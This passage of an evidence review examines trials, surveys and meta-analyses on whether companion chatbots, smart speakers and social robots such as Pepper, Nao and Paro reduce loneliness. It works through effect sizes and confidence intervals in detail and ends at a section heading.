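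The cause of the rise is also unclear. Fréget suggests that some AI conversations reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people less inclined to go out or ring a friend. The instruction to discuss something personal every day could have caused the rise even without AI. In Laban's study of Pepper, people who answered questions about life in the pandemic scored as lonelier than those who answered general ones. A group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped to separate the topic's effect from the chatbot's.

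### Students who did become less lonely

Two studies suggest the opposite. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely college students in which those who used Replika became less lonely. They followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. Any of these activities could have helped, so the study did not test companionship alone. It is still important because few other trials have focused on very lonely people.

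De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group had no programme, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in one. But the control group in the French study also had no programme, and the chatbot users did worse than that group. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot made to support well-being steers people towards helpful habits, whereas the French participants chose their own tools and had little guidance.

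### Does a voice make a chatbot better company?

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, studied 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to type to the chatbot or to talk with it in one of two voice styles, and varied the topics of conversation. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness.

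Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. But it provides fairly good evidence that adding a voice makes little difference, because with about 330 people for each style, it should usually have detected a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A robot that only speaks a chatbot's replies aloud may therefore have little advantage over the chatbot, unless its body or behaviour adds something.

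In Fang's study, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. By contrast, Yan and colleagues found that people who spent more time with Alexa had a larger fall in loneliness. Fang's sample was about 65 times as large, but neither team set how long each person used the chatbot or Alexa. Loneliness may have led some people to talk more, or contented people may have used it more because they enjoyed it more.

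### Do lonely people turn to chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

The same problem affects studies of people who already use chatbots. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults. Those who regularly had personal conversations with chatbots were often lonelier and more isolated than those who did not, especially among men and young people.

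Among people who use companion chatbots, the amount of use seems to be only very weakly related to loneliness. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found a correlation of 0.10 between session length and loneliness, so session length could account for only about 1% of the differences in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly linked to loneliness.

People's reasons for using a chatbot may matter more. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and analysed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them. Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

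People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by about half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Yet across all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Spending hours on interactive stories for fun may be harmless, while heavy use for company may be a sign that a person's needs aren't being met elsewhere. Loneliness was only one of the six things the well-being questions covered, so these results don't measure it directly.

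People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. This suggests that some of them were already worse off before they started. Finnish researchers' interviews with 18 users, described in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, also suggest this. The users often said they had turned to an AI companion during a period of loneliness, grief or a break-up. A survey taken a few months later would find these people lonelier than average, even if the chatbot had helped them.

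### Following the same people for a year

A panel study can improve on a single survey because it shows whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost reports that 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially in each survey.

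Folk and Dunn found that when people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But the researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, while chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

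The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The broader measure is also more stable, so it may have changed too slowly to show a small effect. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against firm conclusions.

Even if people used chatbots more before they became lonelier, that would not prove that chatbots cause loneliness. Suppose a man's friendships start to fade in January. He talks to a chatbot more in May, and by September the friendships are over and he feels lonelier. The chatbot use came before the extra loneliness but did not cause it. Folk and Dunn found no link between major life events and a later increase in chatbot use, which makes sudden shocks such as bereavement a less likely explanation. A gradual loss of friends would be harder to detect.

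The French trial strengthens the concern about harm because its researchers randomly assigned who would chat. But it lasted only four weeks, and many of its participants would not have chosen to confide in an AI every day, whereas the panel followed people who used chatbots by choice.

### Why brief relief may not add up

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from when researchers asked about loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with:

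| Study | Compared with | When researchers measured loneliness | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Journal, YouTube and other activities | Around a single chat | Less lonely |
| Li and colleagues | One-sentence journal | Before and after two weeks | No less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Four times in three weeks | No significant difference |
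| Fréget and colleagues | Carrying on as usual | Before and after four weeks | Lonelier |

The longer trials used versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose questions cover lasting circumstances such as a lack of companionship. Someone can enjoy a chat and feel better for an hour without having anyone new to rely on. The students in Li's study were in a better mood after their chats, but their loneliness had not changed two weeks later.

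Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, offers another explanation. He told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. This is compatible with De Freitas's finding about feeling heard, because a stranger on a train can make you feel heard for 15 minutes, whereas being known usually takes a shared history. A chatbot with a good memory could imitate some of that history, but we don't know whether that would be enough to make people feel known.

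Relief that has to be renewed every day can still be worth having. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, said that chatbots cannot replace the richness of human relationships, but added that "it's not nothing". A widower who dreads the evening may be glad of an hour's company even if his loneliness score is the same a month later. The benefit would be much more doubtful if the chatbot replaced dinner with a friend, as may have happened to some people in France.

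The better trials included few of the people who might gain most, such as 85-year-olds who live alone and rarely go out. Li studied new students, and Guingrich and Graziano recruited paid volunteers online. Both groups could see other people if a chatbot disappointed them, which is harder for someone so isolated. The Echo studies included such people, but they had no comparison group without a speaker, and the device they tested could barely hold a conversation.

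## What do the trials show when they are pooled?

On average, older people became less lonely in studies of social robots. The pooled results do not show that robots work better than voice assistants or chatbots, and they give a care home little assurance that a robot will help its own residents. Reviews published from 2024 to 2026 reach very different conclusions, from robust evidence of benefit to no case for routine use. The conclusions differ mainly because the reviews pooled different outcomes, devices and study designs, and partly because they calculated uncertainty differently.

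### What each review pooled

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. A 2024 review of long-term care, which Satake and colleagues cite as promising, combined eight randomised trials of social robots and found large, significant reductions in loneliness and depression. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of older people, some without comparison groups. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, which is a medium effect by the usual convention, though Mehrabi and Ghezelbash call it large, using criteria from research on ageing.

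Other reviews are less encouraging. Kim and Jeon pooled randomised trials of care robots in people of all ages and found a significant benefit for only one of seven outcomes. Meier pooled trials of many kinds of technology and found no significant effect on loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* also found no significant effect, but pooled only three randomised trials that measured loneliness.

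In the table and the rest of this section, a positive number means an improvement, whatever sign the review used.

| Review | Studies and people | Design | Outcome | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care review, 2024 | 8 studies of older residents | Randomised trials | Loneliness and depression | Large, significant improvement in both |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19 studies, 1,083 older people | With and without comparison groups | Loneliness | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.92) |
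| Kim and Jeon | 34 studies, 2,476 people of all ages | Randomised trials | Seven outcomes, not including loneliness | One of seven significant |
| Meier | 7 studies, 580 people aged 14 to 100 | Randomised trials | Loneliness | 0.21 (−0.17 to 0.59) |
| *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* | 3 studies, 190 older people | Randomised trials | Loneliness | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) |
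| Satake and colleagues | 10 studies of older people | Changes before and after, without comparison groups | Loneliness | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) |

The largest average in the table, 0.67, comes from a review that found no significant benefit. A result can therefore be non-significant because the trials were too few or too inconsistent, even if the robots had some effect.

### A negative review that left out loneliness

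Kim and Jeon did not pool loneliness, so their results cannot contradict the favourable reviews on it. Their seven outcomes were neuropsychiatric symptoms (such as anxiety and delusions in dementia), quality of life, depression, agitation, stress and pain, social and communication skills, and cognitive function. Depression, the closest of these to loneliness, improved by 0.20 standard deviations across seven trials (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.49). But some of those trials involved children, so the average is a poor guide to how a robot affects a lonely 80-year-old.

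The one significant result, for neuropsychiatric symptoms, was 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84). When Kim and Jeon left out each of the six trials in turn, the result lost significance five times. In one of those trials, the results table appears to show anxiety and depression scores rising among people with Paro, but the conclusion describes less stress and anxiety. Kim and Jeon counted the change as an improvement, and without that trial the benefit was no longer significant.

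Their findings also apply mainly to institutions, since 30 of the 34 trials took place in hospitals or long-term care and only two in homes or the community. Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should support sessions led by people, not replace human care. This advice is sensible for a nursing home, but it leaves open what a robot can do for someone who lives alone.

An earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019), reached a similar result. It found 11 randomised trials and pooled nine of the resulting articles. The averages favoured robots for agitation, anxiety and quality of life, but none was statistically significant. The review reported reduced loneliness only in its narrative summary of individual studies, which does not show how much the results vary between studies.

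### When a voice assistant counts as a robot

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash count Alexa as a social robot, and six of their 19 studies fall into a category they call "personal voice assistant". Their average of 0.59 therefore does not measure the effect of robots alone, and it is not evidence that robots are better company than smart speakers.

The review provides a rough comparison of voice assistants and pet robots. They differed by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the confidence interval extends about one standard deviation in each direction, so they could be equally good or either could be much better. The categories are also mixed, because the review counts some robots as voice assistants, including Temi, which moves around, and a South Korean companion robot used by 186 people.

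Some pooled analyses probably also count the same people twice. The two small Echo studies from Nebraska probably describe the same participants, but Mehrabi and Ghezelbash include both, and classify the first group as living in a facility and the second as living in their own homes. Satake and colleagues include both studies too. Counting people twice makes an average look more precise than it is. Kim and Jeon checked for this problem, found four groups of participants that appeared in several papers, and counted each group only once for any outcome.

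### One trial, several effect sizes

Reviewers can also get different answers from the same trial. In 2019 Abbott and colleagues pooled the AIBO trial with the Auckland trial of Paro. Each trial had reported a significant fall in loneliness, but the pooled effect was 0.51, with an interval that includes zero (−0.22 to 1.24). This is probably because Abbott's team compared final scores, which makes the Auckland effect far smaller than the 1.05 that Meier got by comparing changes in scores.

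Meier included only trials that reported enough data to calculate the correlation between people's scores before and after. This rule avoided guesswork, but it excluded eight studies, and the reviewers did not request the missing figures. Only one robot trial remained, in Auckland, and it had the largest effect of the seven. A therapy chatbot had an effect of almost zero compared with a self-help book, but it delivered cognitive behavioural therapy and was not meant as a companion. Meier's overall result is therefore weak evidence against companion robots.

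The pooled effect in Meier may also be too low. In one trial, average loneliness fell from 46.5 to 38.1 among American high-school students who followed an online self-care programme, and from 43.9 to 42.9 in the waiting-list group. The difference between these changes is about 0.7 standard deviations, but the meta-analysis records an effect of zero, which looks like an error. Correcting it would raise the pooled effect from 0.21 to about 0.3, although the confidence interval would probably still include zero.

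Mehrabi and Ghezelbash took the opposite approach to missing data. When a study did not report a standard deviation, they filled in a plausible value based on the others. They did this for almost a quarter of their data, which let them keep more studies but introduced some guesswork.

The review may also have pooled comparisons from before anyone had met a robot. Its chart of individual results includes a time point of 0, defined as before the intervention. A difference between groups at that point cannot be an effect of the robot. In the Auckland trial, including it would make Paro look less effective, because the Paro group started out lonelier. That could explain why the review found smaller benefits in New Zealand, since Auckland was its only trial from there.

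### An average benefit and a benefit in the next care home

The reviews disagree partly because they calculate confidence intervals differently. The standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and the traditional method extends the interval by 1.96 standard errors on each side, however few studies there are. Kim and Jeon used a stricter method, Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman, as did Meier. This method replaces 1.96 with a larger number when there are few studies (2.45 for seven, 3.18 for four and 4.30 for three) and adjusts the standard error for how much the studies' results differ. Kim and Jeon had used an older method in the first version of their paper and switched because the stricter one produces fewer false positives.

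*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials, with 95 people in the device groups and 95 in the comparison groups. The average effect was 0.67, but it could reflect a huge benefit, no benefit or serious harm. About 89% of the variation between the trials was more than chance would explain. More trials would narrow the range of possible effects, and so would finding out why these three disagreed.

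Mehrabi and Ghezelbash tested whether the average benefit was above zero. Kim and Jeon also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects likely in a new setting. All seven intervals included zero. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the interval ran from −0.42 to 1.30, although the average effect was statistically significant.

The prediction interval for the favourable review would also include zero. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash do not give one, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The variance of the true effects between studies was 0.236, and the standard error of the average effect was 0.153. The combined uncertainty is √(0.236 + 0.153²), or about 0.51. With 19 studies, the multiplier is about 2.1, so the interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.7. Their results are therefore consistent with a clear benefit on average but little benefit, or even harm, in some settings.

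### Did better studies find bigger benefits?

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found an average effect of 0.88 in eight studies with control groups and 0.40 in 11 studies without them. They suggest that more rigorous studies measure the true effect of robots more accurately. If they are right, regression to the mean and attention from researchers cannot explain the benefit.

But the results of the eight controlled studies varied too much to support this. Their true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.0, and the confidence interval for their average runs from about 0.05 to 1.71. The published table omits a minus sign, which makes the interval appear to include zero. One control group also seems to have had a robot. The review lists 11 controls for the CARESSES trial, which is the number of residents who had the basic version of Pepper, while only ten had no robot.

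Reviewers also judged the quality of the studies by different standards. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash removed the questions about blinding (keeping people unaware of which group they are in) from their quality checklist because blinding is practically impossible in studies of robots. Fifteen of their 19 studies then scored as moderate to high quality. Kim and Jeon kept blinding in their ratings and judged none of 34 trials to be at low risk of bias. Satake and colleagues rated one of 17 studies as high quality. Researchers aren't to blame for a lack of blinding they can't avoid, but it still makes their results less reliable.

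Unpublished failures could inflate the averages too. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found fewer small studies with disappointing results than they would expect if researchers published everything. They argue that this may not be bias, because a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. But small trials can produce disappointing results by chance. If the true effect of robots is 0.3 and a trial has 15 people in each group, the robot group will end up lonelier than the comparison group about one time in five. A shortage of such results may therefore still mean that some went unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash acknowledge elsewhere that their average may be too high.

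Satake and colleagues found no significant sign of missing studies, but the test they used has little power with only ten.

### Do robots help more in institutions?

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found that robots reduced loneliness more in institutions than in people's own homes. The reduction was larger than at home by about 0.39 standard deviations in nursing homes and independent-living facilities, 0.47 in dementia care centres and 1.89 in hospital. They suggest that residents of institutions have fewer chances to meet people, so a robot meets a greater need.

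The hospital figure comes from a single Turkish study of a robotic cat, with 18 people in each group. That study is also the only evidence for Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's finding that robots work better in Turkey than in the United States. Their equivalent finding for Japan comes from one study of six nursing-home residents with AIBO. They suggest cultural reasons, including Japanese familiarity with robots, but with one study per country they cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the robot, the setting or chance.

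More studies support the finding about nursing homes, but the category also includes older Americans who lived alone in a housing complex with an Echo, a setting quite unlike a nursing home. In nursing homes, a member of staff often accompanies the robot. The 2024 review of long-term care found that group activities with robots reduced depression more than individual ones did, which suggests that other people contribute to the benefit. Residents may do better because the sessions give them more company, rather than because they have less company the rest of the time.

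These reviews of loneliness do not include the home trial by Murayama and Takase, which appeared too late. The trial had a small positive result for people living alone.

### Robots compared with other help for loneliness

Four months before the review appeared, Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Robots may be cure for loneliness* (2025) quoted Mehrabi as saying that the evidence shows social robots will provide "the most effective companionship for seniors". Mehrabi described community programmes, pet therapy and social skills workshops as short-term measures. The meta-analysis did not compare robots with any of these measures, so it does not support this ranking.

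Robots and talking devices seem to reduce loneliness about as much as a typical loneliness programme, though the comparison is rough. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* covered 280 studies of all kinds of programme and found an average effect size of 0.50 in randomised trials and 0.38 in single-group studies. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found 0.59 for robots overall and 0.40 in studies without a control group, and Satake and colleagues found 0.35 for talking devices.

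Psychological programmes appeared to work best in the larger review, and benefits one to six months after a programme ended were similar to the immediate ones. Few of the studies in the reviews of robots followed people for long, so those reviews do not yet provide comparable evidence about lasting benefits.

### The gap between robots and other talking devices

Satake and colleagues made the most direct pooled comparison of robots with other devices. They included only machines that converse without a human operator, and only older people without cognitive impairment. These criteria exclude Paro and AIBO, which do not talk, and BOCCO emo, whose replies came from people. Their pooled result for robots therefore leaves out the three trials in which loneliness fell significantly compared with another group.

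In the four robot studies they could pool, loneliness improved by 0.479 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.935). In six studies of voice assistants, chatbots and screen characters, it improved by 0.274 (0.174 to 0.374). Robots appear to have an advantage of 0.205, but the uncertainty in both averages matters. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its average, so dividing its full width by 3.92 gives the standard error:

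| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for robots | (0.935 − 0.023) ÷ 3.92 | 0.233 |
| Standard error for other devices | (0.374 − 0.174) ÷ 3.92 | 0.051 |
| Gap between the averages | 0.479 − 0.274 | 0.205 |
| Standard error of the gap | √(0.233² + 0.051²) | 0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 0.205 ± 1.96 × 0.24 | −0.26 to 0.67 |

The gap between robots and other devices is smaller than its standard error. If they worked equally well, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 39% of the time. The figures are compatible with no difference, a substantial advantage for robots, or a small advantage for the other devices. To detect a true gap of 0.2 reliably, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.07, less than a third of the present one.

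Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the robot studies. The six studies of other devices agreed closely, but chance would not explain about two-thirds of the variation between the robot studies. Some robots may be much better company than others, or some studies may have given people more to do. With the stricter multiplier for four studies and the same standard error, the interval for robots would run from about −0.26 to 1.22. The robots' benefit would then no longer be statistically significant even on its own, without comparing it with a smart speaker's.

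Even a more precise estimate of the gap would not show that a robot's body caused it, because the studies differed in other ways that may not cancel out. The two averages come from different people in different studies, and neither accounts for the improvement that a comparison group might have made. Programmes in the review's 17 studies lasted from three short sessions to four months. Some devices offered only conversation, while others added singing, dancing, exercise or video calls. In one study, a Korean robot called PIO delivered a six-week cognitive programme, and the exercises may have helped as much as the robot did.

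To calculate the effects, Satake and colleagues needed the correlation between participants' before and after scores, but no study reported it. They assumed 0.5 and report that using 0.3 or 0.7 instead did not change the results much. A few studies also contained scores outside the questionnaire's range, which suggests mistakes in scoring or reporting.

The comparison is also out of date. Satake and colleagues left their only study of a large language model out of the pooled figures because it did not report the averages they needed. The gap of 0.205 is therefore between older robots and older smart speakers, chatbots and screen characters, none of which could converse as current chatbots do. Language models could improve both the robots and the alternatives, and it is unclear from these figures which would gain more.

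## What happens when a robot is tested against a speaker or a chatbot?

People tend to like a robot slightly more than a smart speaker and find it more sociable. They do not reliably tell the robot more than they tell the speaker, and there is hardly any evidence that it leaves them less lonely. In a two-week study, students' distress fell significantly with a robot but not with a text chatbot. However, the difference between the robot and the chatbot could easily be due to chance, and ordinary worksheets reduced distress the most.

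A fair test of a robot's body would keep everything else the same, including the words, the voice and the time people spend with each device. The Huggable trial came close, because the bear on the tablet had the same gestures and the same kind of hidden operator as the robot. Studies of adults seldom match the devices so well. In one, the robot had a livelier voice than the speaker, and in the comparison with a chatbot, only the robot had a voice.

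### Do people like a robot better than a speaker?

In the experiment by Horstmann and Boußard, 50 young adults talked to Nao and 51 to Alexa. A hidden experimenter operated both devices, which asked about wishes for the future and about happy, unpleasant and sad experiences. To encourage people to open up, each device first answered the question itself.

Horstmann and Boußard also varied how the devices spoke. Some participants heard human-like phrases such as "this makes me happy", while others heard machine-like ones such as "your response has been saved and processed". This made it possible to compare the effect of a body with the effect of a friendlier way of talking:

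| Average rating | Alexa | Nao | Machine-like speech | Human-like speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 3.20 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 3.58 |
| Competence | 3.27 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.30 |
| Overall evaluation | 3.03 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.38 |

Participants rated Nao about 0.4 standard deviations more sociable than Alexa and slightly better overall, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for general loneliness (p = 0.074). Human-like speech raised sociability ratings by about 0.75 standard deviations (p < 0.001). A maker could therefore gain more, at much lower cost, by changing what a speaker says than by adding a body.

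This result is puzzling because participants did not rate the human-like speech as more human-like when asked directly (p = 0.77). They may have responded to its warmth without thinking of it as human. Novelty may also have helped Nao, since only 10 of the 50 people who met it had interacted with a social robot before, whereas 35 of the 51 in the Alexa group had used a voice assistant.

In *Voice Over Body?* (2023), Seaborn, Sekiguchi and colleagues did more to isolate the effect of a body. They tested a conversation leader called Bono with 36 Japanese adults aged 65 to 83, in nine small groups. Bono was a robot on one day and a plain conference speaker on another. The robot was modelled on a traditional wooden doll, and it turned its head and moved its arms. Both versions used the same software and synthetic voice, and the order varied between groups.

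Bono's job was to keep a conversation fair. Each person talked for a minute about a photograph they had taken, then answered the others' questions for two minutes. Bono interrupted people who talked too much and invited quiet ones to speak.

Participants rated the robot higher than the speaker. Both had the same voice, so this is useful evidence that a body helps. But the most talkative people had a worse experience with the robot, while talkativeness did not affect ratings of the speaker. Perhaps an interruption is harder to ignore when it comes from something looking at you. Seaborn and colleagues also found that people appreciated having either machine in charge, since it is awkward for a human to cut someone off.

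The details of the robot's body seemed to matter little. During a break, the researchers painted a red blush on its cheeks, and only about a quarter of participants noticed. Nearly as many reported a change in the speaker, which had not changed. People may respond to the presence of a body more than to its details, at least when they are busy talking to one another. The study is weaker evidence about companionship, because the company came from the other people in the group.

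### A robot that seemed to listen

*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) compared Pepper with an Amazon Echo Dot and a laptop. Thirty-one disabled students at the University of Cambridge used all three in a one-hour session. They used each device to find out about lecture recordings and to work through a personal difficulty. On the laptop, they searched the web for the information and described the difficulty in an online form. Each interaction lasted about five minutes.

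Pepper and the Echo Dot used the same speech recognition and ran the same program, which combined scripted questions with replies from the language model GPT-4. Students still felt that Pepper understood their disability better. One said that Pepper "actually listened" to what the student was trying to say.

Voice may explain part of the gap between Pepper and the Echo Dot. Pepper used its own expressive voice and gestures, while the Echo Dot used a standard computer voice that one student called "really monotonous". The same student found Pepper easier to pay attention to.

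The size of the gap is also unclear. In the researchers' statistical model, Pepper's advantage in understanding was 1.16 points on a five-point scale when students discussed a difficulty and 0.98 when they looked for information. But these figures are for a student with none of the seven kinds of disability in the model, and every participant had at least one. For a student whose only disability was autism, the estimated advantage was about 0.3 points for discussing a difficulty and zero for finding information.

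Students rated the Pepper robot as more sociable and more alive than the Echo Dot, but also more disturbing. They rated talking to Pepper as taking no less social energy than talking to the Echo Dot, though some said in interviews that the robot was less tiring. Using the laptop to find information took less social energy than using either talking device.

The students apparently preferred Pepper to the Echo Dot, but after the session they were more apprehensive than before about using social robots to help disabled students (p = 0.012) and thought a robot would be less useful to them personally (p = 0.034).

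### Judging a companion from a film clip

One study seems to point the other way. Advanced Science News' *People prefer voice companions to human-like robots* (2022) describes an experiment at Ohio State University in which 106 people watched an edited clip from the television series *Black Mirror*. In the clip, a lonely woman called Martha talks to an AI companion called Ash. One group heard Ash only as a voice, and the other saw him as a robot that looked almost exactly like a man.

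Among people who saw the voice version, those who had a stronger sense that Ash was present were more likely to recommend him for lonely people. This link did not appear for the robot version. The researchers suggest the robot was unsettling because it was nearly human but slightly wrong, an effect known as the uncanny valley. This explanation is a guess, because participants did not have to explain their answers.

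The link between presence and recommendations in one group is not enough to support the headline that people prefer voice companions. Viewers might have recommended both versions equally often, even if presence affected their judgement of only one.

Imagined use is also weaker evidence than real use. Viewers watched someone else's conversation, in scenes that professionals had written and filmed to produce a particular feeling. They guessed what would help lonely people, who may want different things. They did not have to wait for a slow reply, repeat a misunderstood sentence or keep finding things to say over several days. Because an actor played the robot, the result is weak evidence about machines that nobody would mistake for a person, such as Nao or a furry seal. It is still a reasonable warning against making companion robots look almost human.

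### Do people say more to a robot?

In *Humanoid Form Expands Value of Hotel Room Robot's Interactive Services*, Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2024) put either a humanoid robot or a smart speaker in hotel rooms. Guests used the interactive services more when the robot provided them, and had a better impression of them. Their privacy concerns did not differ significantly between the two devices.

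This evidence is valuable because guests could ignore the device, whereas people in a laboratory usually feel obliged to talk to it. But a hotel stay is short, and a robot in the room is a novelty. Someone who tries every function on the first evening may hardly speak to the same robot after a month at home. Guests may also use a service more without having longer or more personal conversations.

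Laboratory experiments found no such difference. In *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020), each participant answered questions from a Nao robot, a Google Nest Mini speaker and a human experimenter, in random order. The questions covered subjects such as work, money, relationships and health. All three followed the same script, and the human stayed silent while people answered. The same experimenter operated both machines, which participants believed were working by themselves.

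The researchers ran the experiment three times with different people and slightly different questions. They counted the words in each answer:

| Experiment | Participants | Words to the robot | Words to the speaker | Words to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 97 | 90 | 132 |
| Second | 27 | 46 | 47 | 89 |
| Third | 61 | 86 | 85 | 127 |

People said almost exactly as much to the speaker as to the robot. They said more to the human, and significantly more in the two later experiments. There is no sign of a difference between robot and speaker in any of the three experiments, but in the largest, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 22 fewer words to 24 more, so the robot could still have a moderate advantage or disadvantage.

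Laban and colleagues conclude that embodiment affects how much people disclose. Their word counts support this only in that people said more to a human than to a machine. A human differs from a speaker in much more than having a body, so the result does not show that giving a machine a body makes people talk more.

People can treat a robot more like a living thing without telling it any more than they would tell a speaker. In all three experiments, participants judged Nao more capable of sensing and feeling than the speaker. Their voices were also higher when they spoke to Nao, by about 57 hertz in the third experiment. Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, interpret the higher pitch as people adapting to Nao's childlike appearance, much as adults raise their pitch when they talk to children.

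People also sometimes misjudged how much they had said. In the second experiment, they felt they had disclosed more to the robot than to the speaker (3.9 compared with 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), although their answers were the same length. The difference in ratings was not significant in the other two experiments. The higher rating for the robot may reflect how personal the answers felt, which a word count would miss. Still, researchers who measure self-disclosure only with a questionnaire could mistake a pleasant impression of a robot for greater openness.

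### Did people talk about different things?

Chiang and colleagues returned to the recordings from the same three experiments to study what people said. They used software to sort the answers into nine groups by meaning, three for each experiment, and a language model to label the groups. The labels included family relationships, physical fitness and complaints about too little feedback from lecturers. No group contained a significantly larger share of answers to the robot, the speaker or the human than expected by chance.

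The group of answers about lecturers' feedback was the least evenly split, with 12% given to the robot, 46% to the speaker and 42% to the human. But there were only 24 answers in this group, and an imbalance of that size can arise by chance (p = 0.093).

The reanalysis is a weak test of whether people choose different subjects for a robot, because participants answered questions that the researchers had randomly assigned to the robot, speaker and human. If Nao asks about your finances, you will probably talk about your finances, just as you would if the speaker asked. A better test would let people start a conversation about anything they liked.

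It would also help to know how intimate the answers were. Sorting them by topic could group a woman who lists her brothers with one who explains why she no longer speaks to hers, because both are talking about family.

### Two weeks with a robot, a chatbot or a worksheet

The comparisons with speakers mostly lasted minutes, but researchers at the University of Southern California compared a robot with a chatbot for 15 days in students' own rooms. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 38 students. They practised exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Fourteen used Blossom, the small woollen robot from Fu's gratitude study, 12 used a chatbot, and 12 filled in worksheets on a screen.

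The robot, Blossom, and the chatbot used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with the same instructions. Students in both groups typed their messages. Blossom read the model's replies aloud while tilting its head, and between replies its head rose and fell as if it were breathing. The chatbot showed its replies only as text.

Students had to complete an exercise every day for the first eight days and could do as many as they liked in the following week. They answered a 45-question survey of psychological distress at the beginning and end. The groups changed by different amounts:

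| Group | Average distress on day 1 | Average fall by day 15 | 95% confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 67 | 9 | 0.4 to 17.5 |
| Chatbot | 54 | 2 | −11.3 to 14.6 |
| Worksheets | 64 | 18 | 8.4 to 29.1 |

Distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. This doesn't establish that the robot worked better than the chatbot, because the paper tested each group separately and did not test the difference between their improvements. A rough calculation from the reported intervals suggests that the robot group improved by about 7 points more than the chatbot group, with a confidence interval from about −8 to 22. If the robot and chatbot worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

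The chatbot group also had less room to improve, because it started about 14 points less distressed than the robot group. That difference was bigger than the robot group's entire improvement. Kian and colleagues think that differences at the start are unlikely to explain the results, because the three groups' distress scores did not differ significantly on day 1. But with only 12 to 14 people in each group, a test can easily miss a large difference.

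Students who used the worksheets improved most, although the worksheets offered no conversation, voice or physical presence. The gap between the worksheets and the robot could also be due to chance. But the result complicates the case for both devices, because it shows that distress can fall a good deal without any companionship. The exercises may have helped, or the students may have felt better because a stressful term was nearly over.

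### Anxiety before and after each session

Students also rated their anxiety immediately before and after every exercise. Of the compulsory days, anxiety fell significantly on five with the robot, two with the chatbot and none with the worksheets. Kian and colleagues present this as one of the robot's main advantages.

Counting the days with a significant fall in anxiety is a poor way to compare devices, for the reason given earlier. The robot group was slightly larger than the chatbot group and significantly more anxious on day 1 (with a score of 66 compared with 47), and both differences made a significant fall easier to find.

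In a more complete analysis, the researchers combined all the days and adjusted for how anxious people were before each session. Anxiety after a session was 6.3 points lower with the robot than with worksheets, and 6.7 points lower with the chatbot. Since the robot and chatbot were practically the same on this measure, the benefit seems to have come from something they shared, such as an interactive conversation.

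Unease about the robot itself may also help explain why anxiety fell more in the robot group. In interviews, students said they had been nervous about using the robot on the first day. Kian and colleagues suggest that the robot may have raised people's anxiety before sessions, leaving more room for it to fall.

### Which one did students want to use?

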